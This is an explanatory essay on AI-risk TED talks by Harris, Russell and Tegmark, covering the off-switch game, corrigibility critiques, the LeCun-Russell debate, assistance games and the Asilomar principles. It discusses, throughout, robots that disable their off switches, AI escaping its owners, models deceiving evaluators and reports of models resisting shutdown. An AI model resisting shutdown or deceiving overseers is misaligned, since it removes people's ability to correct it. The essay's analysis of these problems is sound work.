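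Another member, Filip Larsen, replied that people would give control away, so nobody would have to seize it. He argued that systems that learn from data make better decisions than we do in some areas, so we will let them make more, and later find that we can't easily disconnect them. He also thought the people building such systems should have to show that the systems were safe. If he were banging explosives together in his kitchen, he wrote, his neighbours could reasonably ask him why there was no risk.

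Larsen has turned out to be closer to the truth. Harris himself was surprised by how readily companies gave their systems to the public. He told Yudkowsky in 2025 that people had earlier imagined the most powerful AI would be shut in a box while its makers decided whether to let it out. Instead, millions of people are using a model as soon as it is useful.

Yudkowsky said that people used to assure him they would keep a dangerous AI in a fortress on the moon. He couldn't prove that companies would be careless, so he argued that even careful ones would fail, because the machine could manipulate the people it talked to. "In reality, yes, in reality, the future companies are just careless," he said.

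That was a little too sweeping. By April 2026 Harris could mention an exception, since Anthropic had just announced a model that it considered unsafe for general release and was sharing only with selected companies. He had expected this kind of decision, but for a different reason. Anthropic was worried that people could exploit the software security flaws the model was good at finding, not that the model would escape.

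### The trouble with a safe machine

Harris then supposed that somebody gets the design right the first time, so the machine behaves exactly as intended. It could design sunlight-powered machines to do any physical work for little more than the cost of raw materials. People would be free to play Frisbee and give each other massages. But under the present economic system, he said, a few trillionaires might appear on the covers of business magazines while everyone else was "free to starve".

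Harris spent only about a minute and a half on the economic risk, though this argument needs fewer doubtful premises than anything else in the talk. It assumes that machines do most jobs more cheaply than people and that their owners keep the proceeds, and it doesn't depend on the machines having bad goals or thinking a million times faster than people.

Tristan Harris described one way this could happen when he discussed the essay "The Intelligence Curse" on the podcast. Countries that live off oil or diamonds often neglect their people, because the government's revenue doesn't depend on people's work. If most of a country's wealth came from AI, its government would have the same temptation, and workers would lose their bargaining power. Norway, which put its oil money into a national fund, shows that a country can avoid this.

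Sam Harris has become gloomier about AI. On Making Sense's *More From Sam* (2025), he imagined AI making perfect films for $14 each, leaving no work for the people who used to shoot, edit or cater them. He pointed out that Americans can't even agree on whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be a good thing. By April 2026 he was also suggesting that it may be easier to persuade people by starting with unemployment and misinformation rather than loss of control, which still sounds like science fiction to most of them.

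Harris also worried that even a safe machine could lead to war. In 2016 he asked what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they heard that a company in Silicon Valley was about to switch on a superintelligence. He argued that a six-month lead would amount to a 500,000-year lead, so the winner would take everything, and that even a rumour could make people "go berserk". In December 2025 he considered the reverse case and said that if China controlled a perfect machine, the chance that America would bomb it was about 50-50.

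This fear depends on the calculation about speed. If laboratories and factories slow the leader down, a six-month lead is much closer to six months of ordinary progress, and rivals have less reason to attack. But governments act on what they believe, so a rumour could be dangerous even if the calculation is wrong.

### A Manhattan Project, and the race in 2026

Near the end of the talk, Harris said he had no solution to the problem apart from recommending that more people think about it. He wanted "something like a Manhattan Project" on AI to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to align the machine with our interests. The project's purpose would not be to build superintelligence, which he considered inevitable. He thought we might have only one chance to get the starting conditions right.

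The Manhattan Project is an odd model for avoiding an arms race, because it was a secret effort to build the atomic bomb before Germany could, and a long arms race followed it. The comparison does convey the scale of effort Harris had in mind.

Ten years later, people developing AI are asking to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He shares Harris's fears that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that authoritarian governments will get the technology if others hold back. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI improves itself,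 and a slower pace overall.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Eleven months earlier, Harris had noted that AI's own builders put the chance of destroying ourselves at perhaps 20%, and said this left us in "dice roll land". The two views are compatible, because 20% can be an honest estimate of the risk from present choices, and people can still make different ones. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

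Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had responded favourably to the proposal in the September essay. Karpf welcomed the criticism of the race but objected to letting Amodei set the pace, since Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Harris's 2016 argument gives this objection some support. He expected companies in a race to do whatever was easiest first, and if he was right, someone outside the race would have to enforce any slowdown.

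Harris has since softened a little on whether AI can be stopped. In December 2025 he still didn't think that stopping it was "in the cards under any regime", but in the same conversation he called for an alliance of democracies with enough economic power over China to "hit the stop button somehow".

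## What did Stuart Russell propose in 2017?

In April 2017, ten months after Harris told his audience that he had no solution, Stuart Russell presented the beginning of one at TED. He proposed that researchers build machines that try to give people what they want but are never completely sure what that is, instead of machines that pursue a fixed objective. He and three colleagues had already proved a small theorem supporting this approach.

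### From Lee Sedol to the coffee robot

Russell began with Lee Sedol's defeat at Go. He said the real world is far bigger than a Go board and much harder to see, but acting in it still means making decisions. He expected machines to learn to read with understanding, and very soon afterwards to have read everything people have ever written. A machine with that knowledge and more foresight than people have would make better decisions than people do.

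He hoped this would be good, since everything people value comes from their intelligence. But he also read out a warning Turing gave in 1951, to show that the worry did not start with Musk, Gates and Hawking. Turing thought that even if people could keep machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel "greatly humbled". Russell said he would return to the power switch later in the talk.

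Russell then turned to the gorilla problem. He imagined a meeting of gorillas who conclude that letting the human line begin was a terrible idea. The comparison doesn't explain what would go wrong, so he went on to ask why better AI might be a catastrophe.

Russell's answer started with the King Midas problem, the problem of a badly chosen objective. Midas got exactly what he asked for, Russell said, and died in misery and starvation. Norbert Wiener had warned about badly chosen objectives in 1960, shortly after watching an early program learn to play checkers better than its creator.

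Even a harmless objective can cause trouble. A robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch and act against anyone who might interfere. As Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He said this is also the plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL has a mission that conflicts with what the astronauts want. One of them manages to switch HAL off only because it is not superintelligent.

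Bostrom had made a similar point about his machine that turns the planet into a computer. Russell's version is easier to check because it doesn't depend on a superintelligence or a grand goal. It is also a problem for anyone who trusts people to unplug a machine that misbehaves, as the software engineer Grady Booch did in his own TED talk.

### Three principles

Russell proposed to design machines on three principles:

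1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, meaning whatever people would prefer their lives to be like.
2. The robot does not know what those values are.
3. The robot learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

Russell called the first principle altruism and the second humility. Such a robot puts no value on its own existence, so it breaks Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect itself.

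Russell applied the principles to the PR2, a robot in his laboratory with a big red off switch on its back. He argued that a PR2 with the fixed objective of fetching coffee would disable the switch and "probably taser all the other people in Starbucks". A PR2 with an uncertain objective would reason that a person will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. Because it wants to avoid doing wrong but isn't sure what counts as wrong, it would leave the switch alone. If someone did press the switch, the robot would learn something about what people want. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, summed up the idea as "robots with uncertainty" when it announced the talk in *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017).

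The same uncertainty would have helped King Midas. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that what we ask for is evidence of what we want, but "it's not ground truth". A robot built the way Russell proposed would have told the king that he probably wanted only a few objects turned to gold.

Russell expected his audience to doubt the third principle, because people behave badly and nobody wants a robot that behaves like them. He answered that the robot would learn people's motives without copying their behaviour. If a passport official takes bribes to send his children to school, the robot can help send them to school without stealing.

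People also make mistakes. Lee Sedol played a move that lost him the game, but he didn't want to lose. A player losing on purpose could have made the same move, and a machine can rule that out only if it already has some information about how people think and the limits of their thinking. Russell said that "the real difficulties, in fact, are us" and that interpreting such mistakes would take "a very complicated model" of human thought. He did not expect a quick solution.

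Russell still saw two reasons for optimism. Machines have plenty of evidence about human values to learn from, since most writing is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Companies also have a strong economic reason to get values right. He imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He said one headline about such an incident would finish the domestic robot industry. This is a good argument about mistakes that customers notice and hate, but companies have much less reason to correct a machine that flatters its users or wastes their time in ways they enjoy.

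### The theorem behind the talk

Russell told the audience that "with suitable use of Greek symbols" one could prove that people are better off with such a robot than without it. He was referring to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a paper he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. The game has one person, one robot and one action that the robot might take. The action is worth an amount U to the person, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot doesn't know U, but it assigns a probability to each possible value.

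The robot can act without asking, which is worth U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer to the person. If it defers, it tells the person what it intends to do and waits for them to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

Suppose the person is perfectly rational, and so always allows a good action and always stops a bad one. Deferring then gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0), the larger of the two numbers. If E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, the theorem is:

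E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring. The right side is the best the robot can do alone, by acting if the action looks good on average and switching itself off if it doesn't. The left side can never be smaller, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every case. If the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, the left side is strictly larger. The robot's only objective is the person's good, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working.

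For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. That falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4, and above that point the robot does better by ignoring the person. The limit also depends on how confident the robot is:

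| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The bottom row shows the ordinary robot with a fixed objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain about what the person wants has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

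They also worked out a more general case, in which the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve:

incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here σ² measures how uncertain the robot is, and E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the real value of the action. The size of the robot's best estimate is |μ|, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot. If the person decides by tossing a coin, E[π′] is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. This is also why the robot treats a person's decision differently from a lightning strike, which could switch it off too but would give it no information about U.

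The same researchers calculated that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, although the formula might suggest making it as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows nothing about what people want is safe but useless. Extra uncertainty makes a robot defer more and help less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. This makes the idea harder to apply to a superintelligence, which would have a great many.

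### Anderson's two questions

After the talk, Chris Anderson asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading literature, discovering that knowledge is better than ignorance, and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that he wanted the robot to learn more about people's objectives. He said it would become more certain only "as it becomes more correct", and its designers would make sure it interpreted the evidence properly. For instance, it would understand that books are biased because they are only about kings, princes and "elite white male people doing stuff".

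Anderson then asked about a simpler rule. Why not hardwire the robot to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off?

Russell told Anderson it would be "a terrible idea" for a robot to always let a person switch it off. He asked him to imagine sending a five-year-old to preschool in a self-driving car. Nobody would want the child to be able to switch the car off on the road, so the car has to judge how sensible its passenger is. In the worked example, a child who presses the switch at random is wrong half the time. Deferring to her is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 2, so the robot does better to carry on.

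It makes sense for a car to ignore a five-year-old's instructions, but this also means that the robot decides whose instructions count. A robot that has misjudged the situation could ignore a worried engineer in the same way. Critics have attacked this part of the proposal, as well as Russell's assurance that the robot would grow more certain only as it became more correct.

### When the robot starts out wrong

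The theorem assumes that the robot doesn't know U but assigns sound probabilities to its possible values. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical framework behind Russell's proposal. In Carey's game, one action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. The robot's formula for human values has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A robot with the error counts the −50 outcome as +54 and takes the first action, whatever the person recommends.

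The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's payoff by 2.5 per game, averaged over all games. No game can add more than 2, so the person is better off without the robot. Adding an off switch makes no difference because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

The same thing can happen in the simpler example. Suppose the robot should be 60% confident that its action is good, but its designers have mistakenly set that confidence at 99.9%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.98 and deferring 9.49, so it ignores her. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. Even if she reaches for the switch, the robot calculates a chance of about 98% that the action is good and she has made a mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't protect people from an overconfident robot, which is the main kind they need an off switch for.

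Carey therefore considered hardwiring the robot to obey, as Anderson had suggested. This works in his game. The person gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot is sound and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the button altogether. Carey also tried compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. That worked when avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the robot slightly better off, for instance because it could use the button's parts for something else.

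Carey concluded that designers should aim for a small, simple shutdown module that they can check line by line and that works even if the rest of the program is full of errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, but he did not claim to know how to ensure that. Russell's example of the five-year-old is a weak argument against such a module, since engineers could make it obey only authorised adults.

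A robot with sound beliefs may also bypass its switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, studied a person and an AI who each know something the other doesn't. In their example, someone wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. The results are worth:

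| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the AI always asks first, her best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Old code can do little harm, so she does best with an AI that sometimes doesn't ask, even though she is perfectly rational.

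That seems harmless when the stakes are a few files. More worryingly, Garber and colleagues found cases in which the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the AI less, made the AI defer less often. A superintelligence would know a great deal that its supervisors did not, so these cases are closer to Russell's real concern than the original game is.

### When the robot has learned enough

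In the original game, the robot can learn about U only by seeing whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors listed this as an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

In the worked example, a robot that learned U for certain would act only when U was +10, which is worth 6 on average. Deferring to the person is worth 6 − 10e, so if she ever makes mistakes, the robot does better to keep her away from the switch until it has learned what she wants.

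*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, sets out this objection in general form. A machine defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it can learn this by studying them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer than a machine with a fixed objective. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now, so that it can later act on what it learns.

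*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a short comic scene. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People rush to switch it off, arguing that it should let them because it still doesn't know which colour they like. The AI asks, and when they tell it red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about the colour, as Russell recommends, but it was certain that it should make paperclips, though nobody had meant it to be.

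In his reply to the post, Russell objected to its complaint that his method only moves the problem up a level, from writing down values to writing correct rules for learning them. Guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless, he said, but writing a procedure that finds it is a real advance. He also maintained that, because the AI would start from weak beliefs and gradually improve them, it would let people switch it off for the reasons in the original paper.

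Eliezer Yudkowsky, speaking for the critics, agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would probably be much simpler than a full list of them. But he said that nobody has such a rule and that an AI whose rule leads it to the wrong values will pursue them and resist correction.

Russell seems to be right that this is progress, and Yudkowsky seems to be right that it doesn't replace an off switch. Once learning is over, people will need the switch only if the robot is wrong about what they want, and by then it will have no reason to leave the switch alone. The proposal offers a period in which a machine accepts correction because it is still unsure. Nobody knows how long that period would last with a superintelligence, and it could be short if, as Russell predicted at the start of his talk, the machine has read everything people have ever written.

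### Whose preferences?

As an AI researcher, Russell thought the hardest part was "the fact that there are lots of us". A robot has to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and there are different ways to do that. He said his group was looking for help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers.

Russell used two imaginary conversations to show how it could go wrong. In the first, a digital assistant reminds a man about dinner for his 20th wedding anniversary, which clashes with his meeting with the secretary-general. The assistant has already delayed the secretary-general's plane to solve the problem. In the second, a tired and hungry man asks his robot to make dinner. The robot tells him that people in South Sudan are in more urgent need than he is, and leaves.

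The robot that leaves is a bigger problem for the theorem than the laughter suggested. In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 or −10 to the robot's owner. If it is also worth 12 to a stranger, a robot that counts both people equally values it at 22 or 2 in total, so the action is always worth doing. Acting at once is worth 14 on average, but deferring to the owner is worth only 13.2, because she thinks only of herself and stops the action whenever it is bad for her. The robot therefore has a reason to disable her switch, even though its beliefs are sound and she has made no mistake about her own interests.

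The proof applies when one person holds the switch and only that person's preferences count. "The Off-Switch Game" lists adding a second human as future work. But Russell said on stage that the robot must respect "the preferences of everybody", and when a machine serves billions of people, some of them will always want to stop it. Deciding whose wish to stop it counts is as much a political question as a technical one.

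### Yann LeCun and the coffee robot

Those critics accepted the coffee argument but doubted Russell's remedy, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, doubted that there was much to remedy. LeCun (2019) argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. He posted the article on Facebook, and Russell joined the discussion there. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote.

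Russell described a small mathematical problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution is always for the robot to press the button. Russell wrote that the objective of fetching the coffee is enough to lead to this, without any hatred or survival instinct.

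Zador replied that killing people is risky because other people will retaliate, so it would rarely be the best plan. Russell answered that it was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, and that he was only showing that nobody has to build in a desire for power. He was right about that, but his robot presses the button because pressing it has no downside, and Zador had a point that a real robot would have to consider the consequences.

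LeCun gave five replies. First, once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why we would be "so stupid as to not include brakes." Third, designers could add new terms to the objective whenever the machine misbehaved. Fourth, even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. Fifth, a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

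Russell thought that people made this kind of mistake all the time, and LeCun soon supplied an example. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell wrote in reply that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and had changed it for that reason. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

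Facebook's experience supports both men. It shows that clever people can easily choose a bad objective, and that they can replace it if the system doesn't resist. LeCun thought he and Russell could probably agree that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever harm appears. But a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent such an update, because it would then do less to achieve its current objective. LeCun's brakes are therefore a good answer for machines that can't interfere with them. In some laboratory tests since then, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about why.

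LeCun's point about the delivered coffee deserves more attention than Russell gave it. A machine has less reason to protect itself when its task has an end, so designers could prefer such tasks. But much of the work people most want to hand over, such as running a business, has no natural end.

Yoshua Bengio, who had encouraged the discussion, suspected that the two sides differed mainly over how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not willing to take such a risk with humanity's existence.

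### How far has anyone used it?

Researchers now call Russell's set-up an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. For years they could solve only very small ones, because the machine has to track everything the person might want and plan for all of it, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

The biggest advance came in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored. The researchers built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals, and this one had more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant predicts what the player wants and will do next, then searches through possible moves as AlphaZero does in Go. To train it, the researchers built a simulated player, partly from recordings of five people building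 houses.

In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the player's own actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. This is an example of Russell's third principle, although nothing in the game gave the assistant a reason to resist being switched off.

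Laidlaw and colleagues, however, described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as part of the dominant way to train general AI assistants, such as chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This rewards the model for approval, one of the two aims Bostrom had suggested, so it may learn to deceive people with answers that only look good. It also has little reason to stay uncertain or to ask what the user meant.

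The Minecraft researchers left language models to future work, but they sketched a method. One model would play a user with a task in mind, the assistant would try to help, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and it would earn no reward for fooling the user, though it might still earn one by fooling the judge. In Minecraft, the plan of the house specifies what the player wants, but most requests to a chatbot have no such plan.

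In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that researchers still largely considered assistance games computationally intractable. They found an exact and fast solution for a special class of these games, in which a single move by the person can reveal the goal. They tested it on a game in which a person and a robot take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. An ordinary robot interprets each move as if the person were working alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't place a block anywhere that will stop it from building that shape.

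The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac designed assumes that the person may be choosing moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the shape the robot expected, putting her block on top would have been a clearer move, so the robot takes a block at the side as evidence that she wants the other shape. One block is enough to change its guess, however sure it was before. This partly answers Carey, because a robot with a bad starting guess can still accept correction, but the shape she wants has to be one of the two that the robot is considering.

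## What did Max Tegmark argue in 2018?

Max Tegmark spoke a year after Russell and spent almost a third of his talk on what sort of future people would want if they could build superintelligent machines. He called this question the elephant in the room that almost nobody talks about, "not even here at TED". It is a larger version of what Russell had said was the hardest part of his problem, how many people there are to please.

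### The rocket

Tegmark compared the development of AI with the Apollo 11 moon mission. The idea came from his friend Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype programmer who later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A rocket needs power, but its crew also have to steer it and know where they want to go. Tegmark discussed the power, steering and destination of AI in turn, spending about five minutes on each, according to Amara's timed transcript.

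Tegmark began his talk with a short history of life that explains the title of his book, *Life 3.0*. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because they can't learn during their lifetimes. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn languages and skills, which he compared to installing new software. Life 3.0, which doesn't exist yet, could also redesign its hardware. He thought pacemakers and artificial knees might have taken people to Life 2.1.

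### A rising sea

Tegmark showed the power of AI as a landscape of tasks. The higher the ground, the harder it is for AI to do the task as well as a person, and the sea covers the tasks AI can already do. The sea rises as AI improves, so he advised people to avoid careers at the waterfront.

For Tegmark, AGI arrives when machines can match people at every task. He pointed out that anyone who says there will always be jobs that people do better than machines is predicting that AGI will never come. He left the date open, noting that most researchers expected AGI within decades, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it would take centuries.

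Tegmark's picture of rising water is better than Bostrom's line from the mouse to Edward Witten because it allows for a machine that is brilliant at one thing and poor at another. By late 2026 the water had covered the Riemann hypothesis but not the ordinary office work that Epoch AI gave its models. But the picture isn't much help in choosing a career, because a task's height represents how hard it is for AI, and people often discover that only when the water reaches it. Few people in 2018 would have guessed that the Riemann hypothesis was lower than planning a research project.

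A sea is also an odd image for a talk about steering, because people can't control the tides. Tegmark's joke that the landscape was suffering from "a kind of global warming" fits somewhat better, because people cause global warming.

### The wisdom race

Tegmark was optimistic about the future as long as humanity wins what he called the wisdom race, between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In the past, he said, people kept up by learning from their mistakes. They invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire, and traffic lights, seat belts and airbags after accidents with cars. With nuclear weapons or AGI, a single mistake could be too many, so he wanted people to plan ahead and get things right the first time.

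Some people had told Tegmark to stop talking about the risks of AI because it was "Luddite scaremongering". He replied that at MIT they call it "safety engineering". He said that before NASA launched Apollo 11, its engineers went through everything that could go wrong when you put people on top of tanks of explosive fuel, and that nobody calls that scaremongering.

But NASA learned from mistakes too. In 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft. Four crewed Apollo flights then tested the equipment before anyone tried to land. AI developers can also practise on weaker systems, but much of the disagreement is about whether what they learn will still apply to a superintelligence. Bostrom used his example of a machine that makes people smile to show that it might not.

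NASA's engineers also knew what each part of the rocket was for, and Tegmark had hoped that AI researchers would understand their machines equally well. In an interview published by Wiblin and Keiran Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution…*, he said he had given up on that. He called the leading systems "humongous black boxes" and said that AI was on the worst-case path, because they had turned out to be so easy to build that safety research had little time to catch up.

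Tegmark's comparison with NASA answers the charge of scaremongering only for people who already accept that AGI is coming, because everyone at NASA could see that the rocket existed.

### Three principles from Asilomar

Tegmark's institute had been holding conferences to try to speed up the wisdom side of the race. In January 2017 it brought more than 100 people to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. CSER (2017), Tallinn's centre, described the meeting as a sequel to one the institute had organised in Puerto Rico two years earlier.

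The result was 23 short principles, which the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups under research, ethics and longer-term issues. Tegmark said that more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed the principles. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives a later count of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

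He picked three of the principles for his audience:

- Nations should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Tegmark went further than the text and said that most AI researchers wanted to ban such weapons. He credited biologists and chemists with winning bans in their own fields, and thought this was why people now associate those sciences with medicines more than with killing.
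- Everyone should share in the wealth that AI creates. If AI makes the economic pie much bigger and we still can't divide it so that everybody is better off, he said, "then shame on us". The audience applauded.
- Governments and companies should invest much more in safety research. Tegmark asked people to raise their hands if their computer had ever crashed, and a lot of hands went up. He wanted systems that are harder to break and harder to hack, and also research on value alignment, so that people don't end up like the West African black rhino.

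It is easy to sign a principle. Under another of the 23, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute complained in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were openly racing one another. Musk had signed the principles before he founded xAI.

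Others thought the principles required too little. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that the two principles on transparency cover only the causes of harm and the reasoning behind court decisions. He expected advanced AI to act in ways too complex and subtle for people to notice, so he wanted developers to disclose what their systems are for and how they work.

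### Four destinations

*Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures. On stage Tegmark had time for four.

Some of Tegmark's colleagues wanted to build a superintelligence and keep it under human control "like an enslaved god", disconnected from the internet and producing wealth and technology for its owners. Tegmark had three objections. He quoted Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and doubted that people were wise enough to handle so much power. He mentioned moral qualms about enslaving superior minds. He also thought the machine might outwit its owners and break out, as Bostrom had warned.

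Other colleagues didn't mind if AI took over and humanity died out, as long as the machines were worthy descendants, like our children. Tegmark asked how anyone would know that the machines had taken on our best values and weren't "unconscious zombies" that had tricked us into thinking of them as people. He also thought that people who didn't want humanity to die out should have a say.

People could instead give up on advanced technology. Tegmark called this suicide "from a cosmic perspective", because without better technology to prevent it, an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other disaster would eventually wipe us out.

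That is a good argument against stopping for ever, but not against waiting. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so a delay of a century would add a risk of about one in a million. Some kinds of progress also don't need superintelligence. In 2022 NASA shifted the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Tegmark's list therefore left out a future that many people would want, with much better technology but no superintelligence, at least for the time being. He later came to favour something close to that.

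In 2018, Tegmark himself preferred what Eliezer Yudkowsky had called "friendly AI", a superintelligence that is nobody's slave and treats people well because its values match theirs. He said it could end disease, poverty and crime and make us "the masters of our own destiny". He didn't claim that anyone knew how to build it. In a later TED talk, Yudkowsky said there was "nothing resembling a real engineering plan" for surviving superintelligence (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

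### Whose goals?

Nobody gives a friendly AI orders, but somebody has to choose its values before it starts work, and that person has as much power as the enslaved god's owner would have had. Tegmark made a similar point about autonomous weapons in the interview with Wiblin and Keiran Harris. He asked who would decide the ethics if such weapons were programmed to behave ethically, and answered that the owner would.

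Tegmark asked whose goals the machines should adopt, and near the end of the talk he suggested that people might not need to agree. Space has enough room, he said, for a friendly AI to build many kinds of society and let everyone choose. His examples were a pious society with strict moral rules, the Burning Man festival all year round, a world of beaches and forests, and virtual worlds run on computers made from a few of the same atoms.

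This would settle many disputes, but only where each side is content to leave the other alone. No amount of intelligence will create a second Jerusalem that both sides accept as the real one. A person who thinks the society next door mistreats its children won't be satisfied with being free to live elsewhere. The children didn't choose to live there, so someone would have to decide when they may leave, and which societies nobody is allowed to build. Even the rule that all people may choose for themselves is a moral view, and many people in the pious society would reject it.

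The people at Asilomar agreed that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" but didn't name any, and they listed the choice of values among the questions that still needed research.

### Did most people want superintelligence?

Tegmark told the audience that his institute had recently done an opinion poll, and that "most people actually want us to build superintelligence". The poll was a survey on the institute's website. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presented answers from the first 14,866 people who took it, on a page that also advertised his book. The wording was fairly balanced, since the question mentioned both the hope of improving civilisation and the worry that the machines would end up controlling us. But anyone could take part, and people who seek out a survey about superintelligence are probably keener on it than most. By his account, the respondents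 agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos, which also suggests that they were not typical of the public.

Open surveys can give very inaccurate results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, mentions one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

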